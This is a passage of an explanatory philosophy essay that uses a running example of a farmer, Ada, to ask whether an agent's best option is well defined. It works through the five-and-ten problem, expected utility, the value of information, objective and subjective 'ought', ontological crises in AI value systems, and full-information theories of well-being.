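The device therefore doesn't refute determinism. Michael Scriven used a similar case in 1965 to argue for an essential unpredictability in human behaviour, and he thought that the available information could not imply the right answer. Rummens and Cuypers reply that it does imply the answer, but the predictor can't write the answer down without making it false. The device isn't evidence of free will either, since a simple machine can also do the opposite of what is predicted.

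In this example the predictor can work out that it will write 0 and that the device will output 1, but it can't write the correct answer on the slip. If the device responds to the predictor's beliefs, or if the predictor and the device are the same person, the limit is on what the predictor can know. For example, if Ada always did the opposite of what she expected herself to do, she could never correctly predict what she would do.

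Ismael explains why determinism doesn't guarantee a perfect predictor. Only the total state of the world fixes the future, and nothing inside the world can learn the total state. In Newtonian physics, however many past events Ada knows about, something else could exert a force she hasn't counted, so she would also have to know that she had left nothing out. In special relativity, tomorrow's events depend partly on events too far away for any signal from them to have reached her today. Ismael also denies that those distant events have already happened in any objective sense, but the limit on Ada's knowledge doesn't depend on this.

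So Ada can't know everything, but full information only requires the facts that bear on her choice. Whether her soil is sound doesn't depend on what she predicts. Rummens and Cuypers similarly point out that an astronomer predicting Jupiter's orbit can safely ignore the tiny gravitational pull her calculations exert on the planet.

The exception is Ada's own decision, which she does not need to predict. Ismael compares deciding to answering the question "What answer are you about to give?", which nobody can answer wrongly. Similarly, whatever Ada decides to do with the field is the right answer to the question of what she will decide. She can therefore choose the answer she prefers and use it to predict the rest.

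### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that treats its own choice as one more fact to prove can fail at a very easy decision. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside, so he can treat it as a function that turns button presses into results. Emmy is part of her environment, so her future actions are among the facts about it.

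Suppose a program can take \$5 or \$10 and receives whatever it takes. It wants as much money as possible, and it knows its own code and the rules of its small universe. It searches for a proof that taking \$5 leads to one amount and taking \$10 leads to a smaller amount. If it finds one, it takes the \$5. Otherwise it takes the \$10. Surprisingly, if the program searches for long enough, it finds such a proof and takes the \$5.

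The proof concerns the sentence $S$: "If the program takes \$5, it gets \$5, and if it takes \$10, it gets \$0." In the program's logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false.

1. Suppose that $S$ has a proof. The program eventually finds it, and takes the \$5.
2. It then gets \$5, so the first half of $S$ is true. It doesn't take the \$10, so the second half is true as well.
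3. So if $S$ has a proof, $S$ is true. The program can prove this much by studying its own code.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a system that can prove "if $S$ has a proof, then $S$ is true" can also prove $S$.
5. So $S$ does have a proof. The program finds it and takes the \$5.

The logic is valid. The statement "if the program takes the \$10, it gets \$0" is true, but only because the program doesn't take the \$10. The program's mistake is to use that statement to predict what it would get if it took the \$10. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the reasoning produces the behaviour that makes its conclusion true.

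The program could instead look for any proof about what its actions lead to, starting with the shortest. In this simple universe, it would take the \$10. But *Embedded Agency* warns that misleading proofs can also be short, and don't get much longer as the universe becomes harder to predict. Making the agent slightly unsure what it will do doesn't always help either. A robot that almost always turns left might reason that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and that a damaged robot would come to harm. It would then keep turning left even if the path on the right was safe.

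An outside observer can easily see that \$10 is better. She treats the program's output as an input to the rest of its universe, sets it to 5 and then to 10, and compares the payments. She doesn't have to imagine the same code producing a different output, which would be logically impossible. Her method works as long as the program affects the universe only through its output. If a second robot runs the same code, she also has to decide whether to change what that robot does, much as someone assessing Suzie's bets has to decide whether to change the past.

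This complication doesn't arise in Ada's field. An observer can replace her decision with each of the three options, let the rest of the world run, and compare the results. The observer doesn't have to exist, because the laws, Ada's ranking and a rule for varying her choice are enough to define the optimum. The orchard is still best for Ada even if her reasoning leads her to dig a pond.

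## Does missing knowledge make the optimum undefined or only unknown?

Suppose Ada no longer knows whether her soil is sound or poisoned, and on her evidence the two are equally likely. Saplings would die in poisoned soil, but a pond there would seal the poison in, which would be worth as much to her as an orchard on sound soil. The pasture is worth the same either way.

| Use of the field | Soil is sound | Soil is poisoned | Expected value |
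|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Pasture | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Pond | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Expected value weights each possible value by its probability, so the orchard's is half of 10 plus half of 0, which is 5.

The orchard is best for Ada if the soil is sound, and the pond is best if it is poisoned. The soil is one or the other whether or not she knows which, so she still has a definite best world. But the pasture has the highest expected value and seems the sensible choice, even though she can be certain it isn't the best option.

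An unwise choice can also turn out to be the best. *Decision Theory FAQ* (Muehlhauser and crazy88, 2013) borrows an example from a textbook by Peterson. In 1700 King Carl of Sweden attacked a Russian army about ten times the size of his own, and won because an unexpected blizzard blinded the Russians. The FAQ calls his decision right because of how it turned out, but irrational because he had no good reason to expect to win.

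The philosopher Frank Jackson devised a case like Ada's with higher stakes. *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent* (Kiesewetter 2011) quotes it in full. Jill is a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which. Jill should obviously give drug A, although she knows that another drug would be better. This also shows that people shouldn't always choose the option most likely to be best, since drug A has no chance of being best.

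*Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991) argues that a morality based on likely outcomes can allow people to favour their family and friends, because people are better at predicting what will happen to those they know well.

Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, discuss a similar case, which they take from Derek Parfit, who credits Donald Regan. Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, which are about to flood. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the right one, all ten miners live, and if they block the wrong one, all ten drown. If they block neither, the water divides between the shafts and one miner drowns. When the two shafts are equally likely, blocking either saves five miners on average, while blocking neither saves nine for certain. The rescuers should block neither, even though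 they know one of the other options would save everyone.

### From ranking outcomes to ranking prospects

Under uncertainty, ranking the outcomes is not enough to determine which option is best. If the pasture were worth 3 instead of 7, Ada would still rank the outcomes in the same order, but the pasture's expected value would be lower than the orchard's or the pond's.

Kolodny and MacFarlane make the same point with a driver approaching a blind intersection on a country road. There is very probably no car coming, so speeding through is very probably the best option in light of all the facts, but it would still be reckless. If the hazard were a mud puddle, speeding through might be reasonable, even with the same probabilities and the same ranking of outcomes. They credit this diagnosis to Allan Gibbard.

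John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied the missing information by considering how an agent ranks prospects as well as outcomes. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose Ada can have either the pasture for certain or a gamble that gives her a thriving orchard with probability $p$ and a dead one otherwise. She prefers the gamble when $p$ is close to 1 and the pasture when $p$ is close to 0. Continuity, one of their theorem's four conditions, implies that she finds them equally good at some value of $p$ in between. If that value is 0.7, and a thriving orchard has utility 10 and a dead one 0, then the pasture has utility 7.

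Another of the conditions, independence, lets us score more complicated prospects. It requires that if Ada finds one prospect at least as good as another, she still ranks them that way when each is combined with the same chance of the same third prospect. So if she replaces any outcome in a prospect with a gamble she finds equally good, she will find the new prospect as good as the old one.

For example, suppose a prospect offers an even chance of a thriving orchard or the pasture. Replacing the pasture with the equivalent gamble gives a total probability of $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.85$ of a thriving orchard, with a dead one otherwise. Every prospect reduces in this way to some chance of the best outcome, and a higher chance is better. On Ada's scale this prospect scores 8.5, which is also its expected utility:

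$$EU = \sum_i p_i\,u(o_i) = 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 7 = 8.5$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $o_i$ and $u(o_i)$ is its utility.

In Ada's actual choice, planting the orchard and digging the pond are each equivalent to a 0.5 chance of the best outcome. The pasture is equivalent to a 0.7 chance, so it ranks highest.

The scale's endpoints, 0 and 10, are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale. The FAQ calls this an interval scale because the differences between scores are meaningful but their ratios are not. Ada can say that the step from a dead orchard to the pasture matters more to her than the step from the pasture to a thriving orchard, but not that one outcome is twice as good as another.

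Someone else might rank the three outcomes in the same order but find the pasture and the gamble equally good at 0.3. For her the pasture has utility 3, and she should gamble on the orchard or the pond. She and Ada can agree about every fact and every comparison between worlds and still choose differently because they have different attitudes to risk, which are further facts about them. If Ada has no settled attitude to some risks, her ranking of prospects has gaps, even if her ranking of worlds is complete.

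Some people's attitudes to risk don't fit any set of utilities. In a puzzle published by the economist Maurice Allais in 1953, many people prefer a certain \$1 million to a prospect with an 89% chance of \$1 million, a 10% chance of \$5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of \$5 million to an 11% chance of \$1 million. The second pair of prospects is the first pair with an 89% chance of \$1 million removed from each, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain \$1 million to prefer the 11% chance of \$1 million too. These people may be making a mistake, but it isn't obvious that giving up some expected money for certainty is one. If it isn't, an agent's values could fix which world is best for her without making expected utility the right way to rank her prospects.

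### Choosing without probabilities

Ada's calculation also needs probabilities, and she may have no idea how likely it is that the soil is poisoned. Muehlhauser and crazy88 survey several rules that decision theorists have proposed for such cases. Maximin picks the option with the best worst outcome, which is the pasture. Maximax picks the option with the best possible outcome, so the orchard and the pond tie. A compromise weights the best and worst outcomes by the chooser's degree of optimism, from 0 to 1. Under this rule, Ada should gamble if her optimism is above 0.7.

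These rules all have awkward results. Suppose one act pays \$1 or \$10,001.01, depending on some unknown fact, and another pays \$1.01 whatever happens. Maximin selects the second act, which gives up a chance of \$10,000 more to avoid the risk of getting a cent less.

Another approach is to treat possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to think one is more probable than another. This again gives Ada even odds. But she could divide the possibilities into four: sound soil, and soil poisoned with arsenic, lead or copper. If she gives each a probability of 0.25, the soil is poisoned with probability 0.75, and the pond's expected value is 7.5, which is higher than the pasture's. The FAQ makes this objection using the example of rain, which can count as a single possibility or be split into heavy and moderate rain.

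So Ada may have no uniquely best choice given what she knows, because different rules and different ways of dividing up the possibilities lead to different choices. The actual soil still determines which world is best.

### The value of finding out

If Ada could learn the condition of the soil before choosing, she would plant the orchard on sound soil and dig the pond on poisoned soil. She would get 10 either way. Without the information, the most she can expect is 7, so the information is worth 3:

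$$\tfrac12\max(10,7,0)+\tfrac12\max(0,7,10)-\max(5,7,5)=10-7=3$$

She should pay for a perfect soil test if it costs her less than 3 on the same scale.

An imperfect test may be worth much less. Suppose it gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever kind of soil she has. If it reports sound soil, the orchard's expected value rises to 8, which is 1 more than the pasture's. The pond does equally well after a report of poison, so the test is worth 1. In this example, a test has to be right more than 70% of the time to be worth anything, because with a less accurate test she would choose the pasture whatever it reported.

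Free information can't lower the expected utility of an agent who uses it properly, since she can always ignore it and choose as she would have done. (This assumes that learning has no other effects, such as changing what she wants.)

But the best history doesn't include paying for the test. If the test costs 1, Ada gets 9 by testing and then choosing correctly, but 10 by choosing correctly through luck. Like the pasture, the test is a sensible choice she knows isn't optimal.

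What is objectively best depends on the agent's actual situation, which can include her ignorance. If she knew everything, her situation would be different, and something else might be best. *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) therefore rejects the inference that, because a fully informed person would have nothing to learn, nobody ever objectively ought to learn anything. The agent might also value knowledge for its own sake, in which case the best history could include a good deal of study.

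An agent's ignorance may also affect which worlds she can bring about. Someone who doesn't know the combination of a safe can still turn the dial to the right numbers. If opening the safe counts as one of her options, she only fails to know which option is best, but if it doesn't count, her ignorance makes her set of options $A$ smaller. The distinction matters for a long sequence of steps that nobody could plausibly guess, but Ada already knows how to plant an orchard and dig a pond, so both belong in $A$.

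### Does "ought" follow the facts or the evidence?

Objectivists hold that people ought to do what is best given all the facts, including unknown ones. Kolodny and MacFarlane suggest asking what an omniscient being would advise. Subjectivists hold that what people ought to do depends on what they know, and Kiesewetter defends a version on which it depends on the evidence available to them.

Critics usually complain that objectivism gives no guidance. The objectivist G. E. Moore replied that people can be justified in believing they ought to do something if it is probably the best option. This doesn't help Jill or the rescuers, who know that the sensible option is not the best one. Kiesewetter thinks objectivism would actively mislead Jill. If she believed it, she would have to conclude that she ought not to give drug A, because she can't give the cure without avoiding drug A. Acting rationally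 on that conclusion would mean taking a 50% risk of killing a patient who has a skin complaint.

Objectivists can say that Jill would deserve blame for gambling with her patient's life, even if she happened to do what she ought. Kiesewetter answers that this does not explain how Jill can reason her way to choosing drug A.

Subjectivism has trouble explaining advice. Suppose a rescuer says that she ought to leave both shafts open, and someone who knows the miners' location replies, "No, you ought to block shaft A." The adviser seems to disagree with her and to be right. But if "ought" depends on what the rescuer knew when she spoke, she was right and the adviser is wrong.

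Kiesewetter's solution is that what someone ought to do depends on the evidence she will have when she acts. By then the adviser will have told her where the miners are, so his advice is true, partly because he gave it. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that the adviser could correctly think that the rescuer ought to block shaft A even if she can't hear him or doesn't trust him. Kiesewetter denies this if she can't hear him or has good reason to distrust him, because blocking a shaft would then be too risky for her. If her distrust is unreasonable, she ought to take the advice, since she has the evidence and is ignoring it. This seems plausible, although it means that someone who knows the cure but refuses to share it can truthfully tell Jill that she ought to give drug A. Kiesewetter accepts this but says the remark is misleading, because it suggests that no better information is available.

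Kolodny and MacFarlane argue against the view that "ought" has two senses, one objective and one subjective. They argue that the rescuer and the adviser would then be talking past each other, and that two senses aren't enough. An adviser who doesn't know where the miners are might still know more than the rescuer about how the water will flow, and so recommend something that is best neither by the rescuer's evidence nor by all the facts. Jackson called the result an "annoying profusion of oughts".

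The rescuers can accept that they ought to block shaft A if the miners are in A, and shaft B if the miners are in B. Since they know the miners are in one of the two, it seems to follow that they ought to block A or ought to block B, which contradicts the obvious conclusion that they ought to block neither. Kolodny and MacFarlane deny that this follows, because they reject the general validity of modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026) explains that, on their view, information both narrows down the possibilities and changes how they are ordered. For Ada, supposing that the soil is sound raises the orchard from joint last to first. Bronfman and Dowell (2014), in *The Language of Reasons and Ought*, argue that the more standard theory of words like "ought" can handle MacFarlane's challenge.

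Partial knowledge of the optimum can be a bad guide. Muñoz and Spencer, in *Knowledge of Objective ‘Oughts’*, point out that if you objectively ought to block shaft A, you objectively ought to block a shaft, just as someone who ought to go to Paris ought to go to France. The same is true of shaft B. So the rescuers know that they objectively ought to block a shaft, but it is false that they should block one given their evidence. Muñoz and Spencer conclude that objective "oughts" don't have the authority people tend to give them, even when they are known. *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* disagrees about this case, because giving the rescuers full information would change their situation. As they are, they ought to block a shaft only if they would happen to pick the right one.

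The puzzle mostly disappears if the options are whole histories. "Do something other than the pasture" then describes a group of options, not a single one. The group contains both the best and the worst world Ada could bring about, and knowing that the best is in there doesn't make it wise to pick at random.

The dispute about "ought" does not affect which outcome is best. Objectivists and subjectivists agree that blocking the correct shaft has the best outcome, but disagree about whether the rescuers ought to aim for it. The phrase "the best option for Ada" can mean either the option that leads to the best world or the option with the best prospect, so people who use it should specify which they mean.

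### When the agent's concepts are wrong

So far Ada has known the possibilities and been unsure only which one is actual. In an ontological crisis, the concepts behind her values turn out not to fit the world, so learning every fact about the soil may not reveal how good the orchard is by her standard.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that believes in classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it is no longer obvious which states satisfy its goal. One could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's observations, which stay the same when its theory changes. De Blanc rejects this because people who build such an agent usually want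 it to change the world, and its observations are only a proxy for that.

He proposes a way to carry a utility function from an old model to a new one. Both models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent takes an action $x$, the state changes, and the new state produces an observation. The table $T^x$ gives the probability of each new state given the previous one, and the table $A$ records which observations each state produces.

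The procedure looks for a map $\phi$ that assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is the expected utility of the old states under that distribution. For example, if a new state maps with equal probability to two old states with utilities 4 and 8, its utility is 6.

To find $\phi$, de Blanc asks how well each model can imitate the other. Start with a new state, translate it into the old model, use the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translate the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts. The same should hold in the other direction, using a second map $\phi^{-1}$ (which need not be an exact inverse), and the two models should also predict similar observations. He measures how far apart two sets of predictions are by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D$, which is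 zero when they match and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. The procedure picks the two maps that make this total as small as possible:

$$\sum_x \left[D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})\right]+D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi)+D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})$$

The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. (The paper prints an extra factor in each of the last two terms, but the tables would then be the wrong sizes to multiply, and its description in words matches the version here.)

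De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares. The agent can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best map the program found matches each end with the same end in the old model. The second and fourth squares match the old second and third, and the middle square is split about evenly between those two. The right end therefore gets utility 1 and every other square gets 0, as one would expect.

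This is a good result, but it depends on choices that the facts don't determine. De Blanc concedes that, "stretching plausibility a bit", the agent might want to stand one step from the right end, because the corridor is longer than it thought. The right end and the square three steps from the left end are different places in the longer corridor, but they were the same place in the old model, so the agent had no reason to decide which it cared about.

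The measure of distance is also a choice, since predictions can be compared without Kullback–Leibler divergence and actions can be given unequal weights when the results are added up. The program also found several maps that it couldn't improve by small changes, and de Blanc reports the best from ten runs. If one map is better than all the others, finding it is only a problem of computation, but two quite different maps could tie for best.

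They would tie, for instance, if two hidden states in the old model produced the same observations and responded in the same way to every action. The agent might value only one of them, as someone might want a real diamond and not a perfect fake. De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the models and not on how their states are labelled, so the map can't pick out the state the agent values. He calls his method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models.

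### Values that refer to nothing

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* describes the difficulty more generally. People mostly value things they infer rather than directly observe, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. These are latent variables in their models of the world. People also want the things themselves, not just the belief that they have them. Someone who wants a missing friend to be alive and happy wants that to be true even if she never finds out.

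This makes sense only if the latent variable corresponds to something. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but ghosts don't exist. If an AI that tries to help her uses her model of the world, its predictions may be wrong. If it uses a better model, her values may not be defined in it.

Suppose Ada's soil is sound and the orchard is worth 10 to her, but 4 of those points are for pleasing the spirit of the field, which she believes is fond of apple trees. There is no spirit. If we remove that part of her values, the orchard is worth 6 and the pasture, worth 7, is best. But perhaps she learned about the spirit from her grandmother, and pleasing it was a way of honouring her. If we reassign the 4 points to honouring her grandmother, the orchard is still worth 10 and remains best.

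Neither a soil test nor a complete physical description of the field can settle this. Facts about Ada may settle it, if she already cared about her grandmother for her own sake or has a view about how to revise her values when they turn out to rest on a mistake. If neither is true, someone has to choose between the two translations, and until then it is undefined whether the orchard or the pasture is best.

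Many concepts survive a change of theory well enough. Wentworth points out that "tree" refers to a pattern found all over the Earth, which even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognise. Someone who loved trees before biologists discovered cells didn't have to redefine what they loved afterwards. Even when a concept fails, the best choice may stay the same. If only 2 of the orchard's 10 points had depended on the spirit, the orchard would be worth at least 8 on either translation and would still be optimal.

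### Possibilities nobody has thought of

An agent can also lack a concept. Wentworth notes that genetic engineering might not fit a premodern thinker's model of the world at all. Economists and philosophers call such an agent unaware of the possibility, which is different from thinking it unlikely. They say her awareness grows when she first conceives of it.

Missing knowledge often leaves the optimum defined but unknown. Suppose Ada has never heard of truffles, which would grow well on her land and give her more of the food and income she already wants. Growing truffles is still the best use of her land. Her values already apply to truffles, much as someone who cares about people in general cares about strangers she has never thought of.

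But a discovery can also raise a question that her values don't answer. Suppose she learns that someone could engineer her apple trees to feel something like contentment when people look after them. She has views about contented animals and about healthy trees, but she may have no view about contented trees. If her existing values don't determine whether such an orchard is better than an ordinary one, her ranking contained no hidden answer, and she has to extend it to compare the two.

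Ada must also revise her probabilities when she discovers a new possibility. If she thinks that sound and poisoned soil are equally likely and then realises that the soil could be waterlogged, a natural rule, which economists call reverse Bayesianism, is to keep the first two equally likely. She might give waterlogged soil 20% and the others 40% each, but the rule doesn't determine the 20% figure or how much a waterlogged orchard is worth to her.

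She may suspect that there are possibilities she hasn't thought of. But she can't calculate the value of discovering them as she did the value of the soil test, because that calculation needed a probability and a utility for every outcome. She can add "something else" to her list and give it a probability, but she has no good way to decide its utility.

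## What if more information would change what the agent wants?

Learning about her soil can change what Ada should do with her field without changing what she values, but other kinds of knowledge might change her values. Suppose she ranks the orchard highest, at 10, and scores the pond at 0 because she has never lived near water. If she knew what it was like to have frogs and herons outside her window, she would score the pond at 12 and prefer it to the orchard. Which option is best for her therefore depends on whether we use her actual ranking or the one she would have with full information.

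Many philosophers think the informed ranking is the one that matters. According to full-information theories, what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her would want. These are mostly theories of well-being, so they leave out some of her wants, such as a wish to help a stranger even if it makes her worse off. But the same method could produce a ranking of whole worlds that covers everything she cares about, and most of the objections to these theories would still apply.

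### From a glass of petrol to an ideal advisor

Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and thinks his bottle contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. The man wants to mix the liquid with tonic and drink it, but Williams denied that he has a reason to. His basic desires can stay the same when he learns what is in the bottle, because he wanted gin all along and was only wrong about how to get it.

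Information can also seem to change what people want for its own sake. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of someone who has no desire for pineapple because she has never tasted it, but would love it if she tried it. Pineapple could still be good for her even though she doesn't want it now.

Sobel traces full-information theories back to John Stuart Mill, who held, roughly, that one thing is better for a person than another if she would prefer it when fully acquainted with both. Henry Sidgwick then considered defining a person's good as what she would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like. The emotional part is important in Ada's case because she could know how many frogs to expect without knowing how much she would enjoy them.

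Richard Brandt's 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right* develops the idea as a process similar to therapy, in which a person reflects repeatedly and vividly on the relevant facts. On his account, a desire is rational if it would survive this process or result from it.

In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) shows how the theory becomes more demanding as it is revised to answer objections. The simplest version equates what is good for someone with what she desires. This fails if she wants a strong drug and doesn't know about its long-term effects, so the next version equates her good with what she would desire if she were informed about the drug. She may also need information about her alternatives, the intelligence to understand it all, and first-hand experience of the lives she could lead. She also has to be instrumentally rational, meaning that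 she chooses effective means to her ends.

An informed version of a person may be very unlike the actual person. In Shemmer's example, a labourer with little education has an informed self who has studied mathematics and loves proving difficult theorems. The informed self would like to spend the evening on a hard problem, but that doesn't make doing so good for the labourer.

Peter Railton's 1986 solution was to ask what the informed self would want the actual self to want or pursue. The informed self acts as an ideal advisor and takes the actual person's limitations into account. For example, an advisor with a trained palate might choose an expensive wine for herself but recommend a cheap one to someone who couldn't taste the difference.

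David Lewis applied a similar idea to values in general in the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989; Lewis's contribution reissued 2009). Dispositional theories explain value by how people would respond under suitable conditions, much as one might explain yellow as the colour that looks yellow to normal people in good light. Lewis held that values are exactly the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. He took valuing something to be desiring to desire it, so a smoker who wishes she didn't crave cigarettes doesn't value them. His ideal conditions require us to imagine the thing accurately and completely, but not to know every fact.

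### The conditional fallacy

Railton's version also avoids what philosophers call the conditional fallacy. The fallacy is to define a fact about someone's actual situation in terms of what would be true in a different situation, when the change of situation could alter that fact.

Suppose Ada would benefit from Italian lessons. A version of her who knew everything would already speak Italian and have no use for them. If Ada's good were whatever her informed self wanted for her own informed life, the lessons would do Ada no good, which is absurd. Similarly, someone who already knows who the murderer is in a detective novel may no longer want to read it. In both cases, becoming informed removes the want being tested. An ideal advisor can still want the actual, uninformed Ada to take the lessons and enjoy the novel.

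Asking what the advisor would want Ada to *want* can still go wrong. If Ada lies awake because she is so anxious to sleep, her advisor might want her to stop wanting sleep, even though sleep would still be good for her. It seems better to ask what the advisor would want Ada to have, or which world the advisor would want her to bring about.

Shemmer's more serious objection is that Railton doesn't specify how the advisor should decide what to recommend. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, this shows what suits John rather than what is good for the neighbour. Similarly, an advisor who wants a life of leisure for herself and a life of hard work for her actual self may simply be unkind.

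Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because being benevolent towards someone means aiming at her good, which is what the theory was supposed to define. Shemmer instead suggests that the advice must be reasonable, and that the advisor must be able to justify it, at least in principle, to someone whom the actual person has good reason to trust. Suppose the advisor has undergone a religious conversion that the evidence permits but doesn't require. She may want her actual self to convert too, although it would be unreasonable for her actual self to do so. Shemmer considers four interpretations of Railton's theory and argues that only one gives a coherent and definite account of well-being, and that even this one conflicts with ordinary intuitions.

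The circularity matters less if the aim is to rank worlds rather than define well-being. The advisor could then apply Ada's own basic values, corrected for ignorance. But someone would have to say which of Ada's values are basic, and her dislike of ponds might be one of them.

### Can one person compare every life?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the full-information approach is unworkable because no single viewpoint allows someone to compare all the lives she might lead. The argument relies on the claims that some lives have to be lived before anyone can judge them properly, and that living one life can prevent her from experiencing another as she otherwise would have.

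Suppose Ada's advisor learns about the possible lives from accurate reports. She could read that evenings by the pond are peaceful and still not know what that peace is like. Scores don't solve the problem, because the Ada who lives by the pond and the Ada who lives by the orchard may both rate their lives nine out of ten but use the scale differently.

*Against utilitarianism*, Gwern's essay reconstructing Sobel's argument, collects several replies. Anton Tupa argued in a 2006 thesis that the advisor can judge a life from facts she could state in words, without adopting the viewpoint of the person living it. He doubted that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. This reply works if what matters is a quantity such as total pleasure. But full-information theories appeal to what people want once they are acquainted with their options, and tasting pineapple can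 change what someone wants even if she has read a lot about it.

A reader of the essay suggests that Sobel is repeating a fallacy from the puzzle about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any. Philosophers disagree about whether Mary learns a new fact when she first sees red or only gains an ability, such as imagining red. The answer makes little difference here, because an advisor who couldn't imagine a life would also have trouble comparing it with others.

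The advisor could instead live all the lives herself. If she lives them one after another, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones. In Sobel's example, after several first kisses she can no longer experience one as a person who has never kissed anybody, and changing the order of the lives doesn't help.

To avoid this, the advisor could forget each life before beginning the next and recover all her memories at the end. She would then have experienced every first kiss as a first kiss. But she would have to judge the lives afterwards, and remembering a life among thousands of others is very different from living it. For example, a nun's certainty about her faith may be central to what her life is like. An advisor who remembers that certainty alongside hundreds of lives without religion no longer shares it, so she may misjudge how good the nun's life was from the inside.

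Sobel also suggests that the process might drive the advisor mad. Even if it didn't, she might find ordinary life so limited that she thought her actual self would be better off dead, as someone might feel about her own life after a severe brain injury. Gwern dismisses both worries because they treat the advisor too much like a human being. They do seem weaker than the problem about memory. An advisor who understood Ada would know that Ada doesn't experience her life as a loss, and could judge it by what it is like for Ada.

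Murphy (1999) quotes a more general version of Sobel's complaint, that the limitations the theory removes are fundamental to how people value things. A harvest may matter to Ada partly because she will see only forty of them. Someone who remembers a million harvests may be unable to care about a single harvest in the same way.

Another reply is to settle for rough comparisons. Stephen Campbell, in a 2006 thesis, proposed that the advisor compare lives in pairs and use points to deal with ties and inconsistencies. He argued that the result needn't be perfectly precise, since people can't compare flavours of ice cream precisely either. Gwern goes further and rejects the assumption that the advisor must never make a mistake. If one possible case were enough to defeat an ethical theory, every theory would fail, because one can always invent a situation that depends on a question nobody could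 compute the answer to.

This is a good reply for someone who uses an imagined advisor to find out what is good, but it works less well for a theory on which the advisor's wishes make things good. On that theory, a mistaken advisor would have to be wrong about something other than her own wishes, and the theory includes nothing else for her to be wrong about. If she is only an imperfect version of a better advisor, the theory still needs the better one.

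### Would the advisor have any authority?

Even if an ideal advisor is possible, the actual person may not care what the advisor wants. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about. She describes the appeal of a bird's-eye view of every life a person could lead, but argues that the wishes of someone with that view may lack this connection.

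In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) illustrates this with a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor can't fully understand how much this hurts them without empathising with them. But if the person has little empathy, she may not care what the advisor wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her wants it.

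Railton could reply that the advisor would take the hatred of chocolate into account and recommend something else. This answers the pie example but not the one about the friends. An advisor who has come to care about the friends may want the actual person to become kinder, and the actual person may see this as a stranger's wish.

Rosati doesn't think the advisor has to be the same person as the agent in the ordinary sense. Shemmer reports Rosati's view that we can accept the advisor's authority if the advisor's standpoint addresses the concerns that made us seek a wider view. This test seems sensible. If Ada asks why her advisor prefers the pond, "You would love the frogs" addresses something she cares about, but "I have lived as a hermit and no longer like apples" doesn't.

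Rosati argues that full-information theories identify people with their current motivations, although someone may have ideals that conflict with them, as when an irritable man wants to become patient. Beaulieu (1997) replies that ideals can be part of a person's motivations, so a fully informed self can consider them too. That seems right, but it doesn't determine how much weight an ideal should have against the person's other wants.

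Rosati's other main argument is that the advisor may be impossible. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream doesn't usually change someone's tastes, so one person can try both and compare them. It is harder to compare a life of sympathetic attention to other people with a life of stubborn insensitivity. To appreciate either fully, a normal person has to be a certain sort of person already. Norlin explains that an advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no independent personality from which to prefer one. (How to judge choices that change the chooser is a larger problem, which also arises without an advisor.)

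Norlin objects that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such an advisor leads to difficulties, not that one is impossible. Beaulieu, according to Gwern's summary, argues that enough memory would let one person appreciate quite different viewpoints. Norlin also points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that require knowledge of everything about one's options. A more modest theory could consider what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing.

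The modest theory is more believable, but the best world then depends on where the limit on information is. Brandt counted only information available to the science of the person's own day. Gwern's essay quotes the complaint that this makes what is good for a person depend implausibly on when she lives. Suppose two women have the same tastes and identical fields, but one lives before anybody has discovered that a certain pond plant slowly poisons people. On Brandt's standard, the pond might be best for her, although it would harm her just as much as the other woman. The limit could instead depend on the person's mental capacities, but people can extend those by studying, so someone has to decide how much study to allow.

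### Does more information improve what people want?

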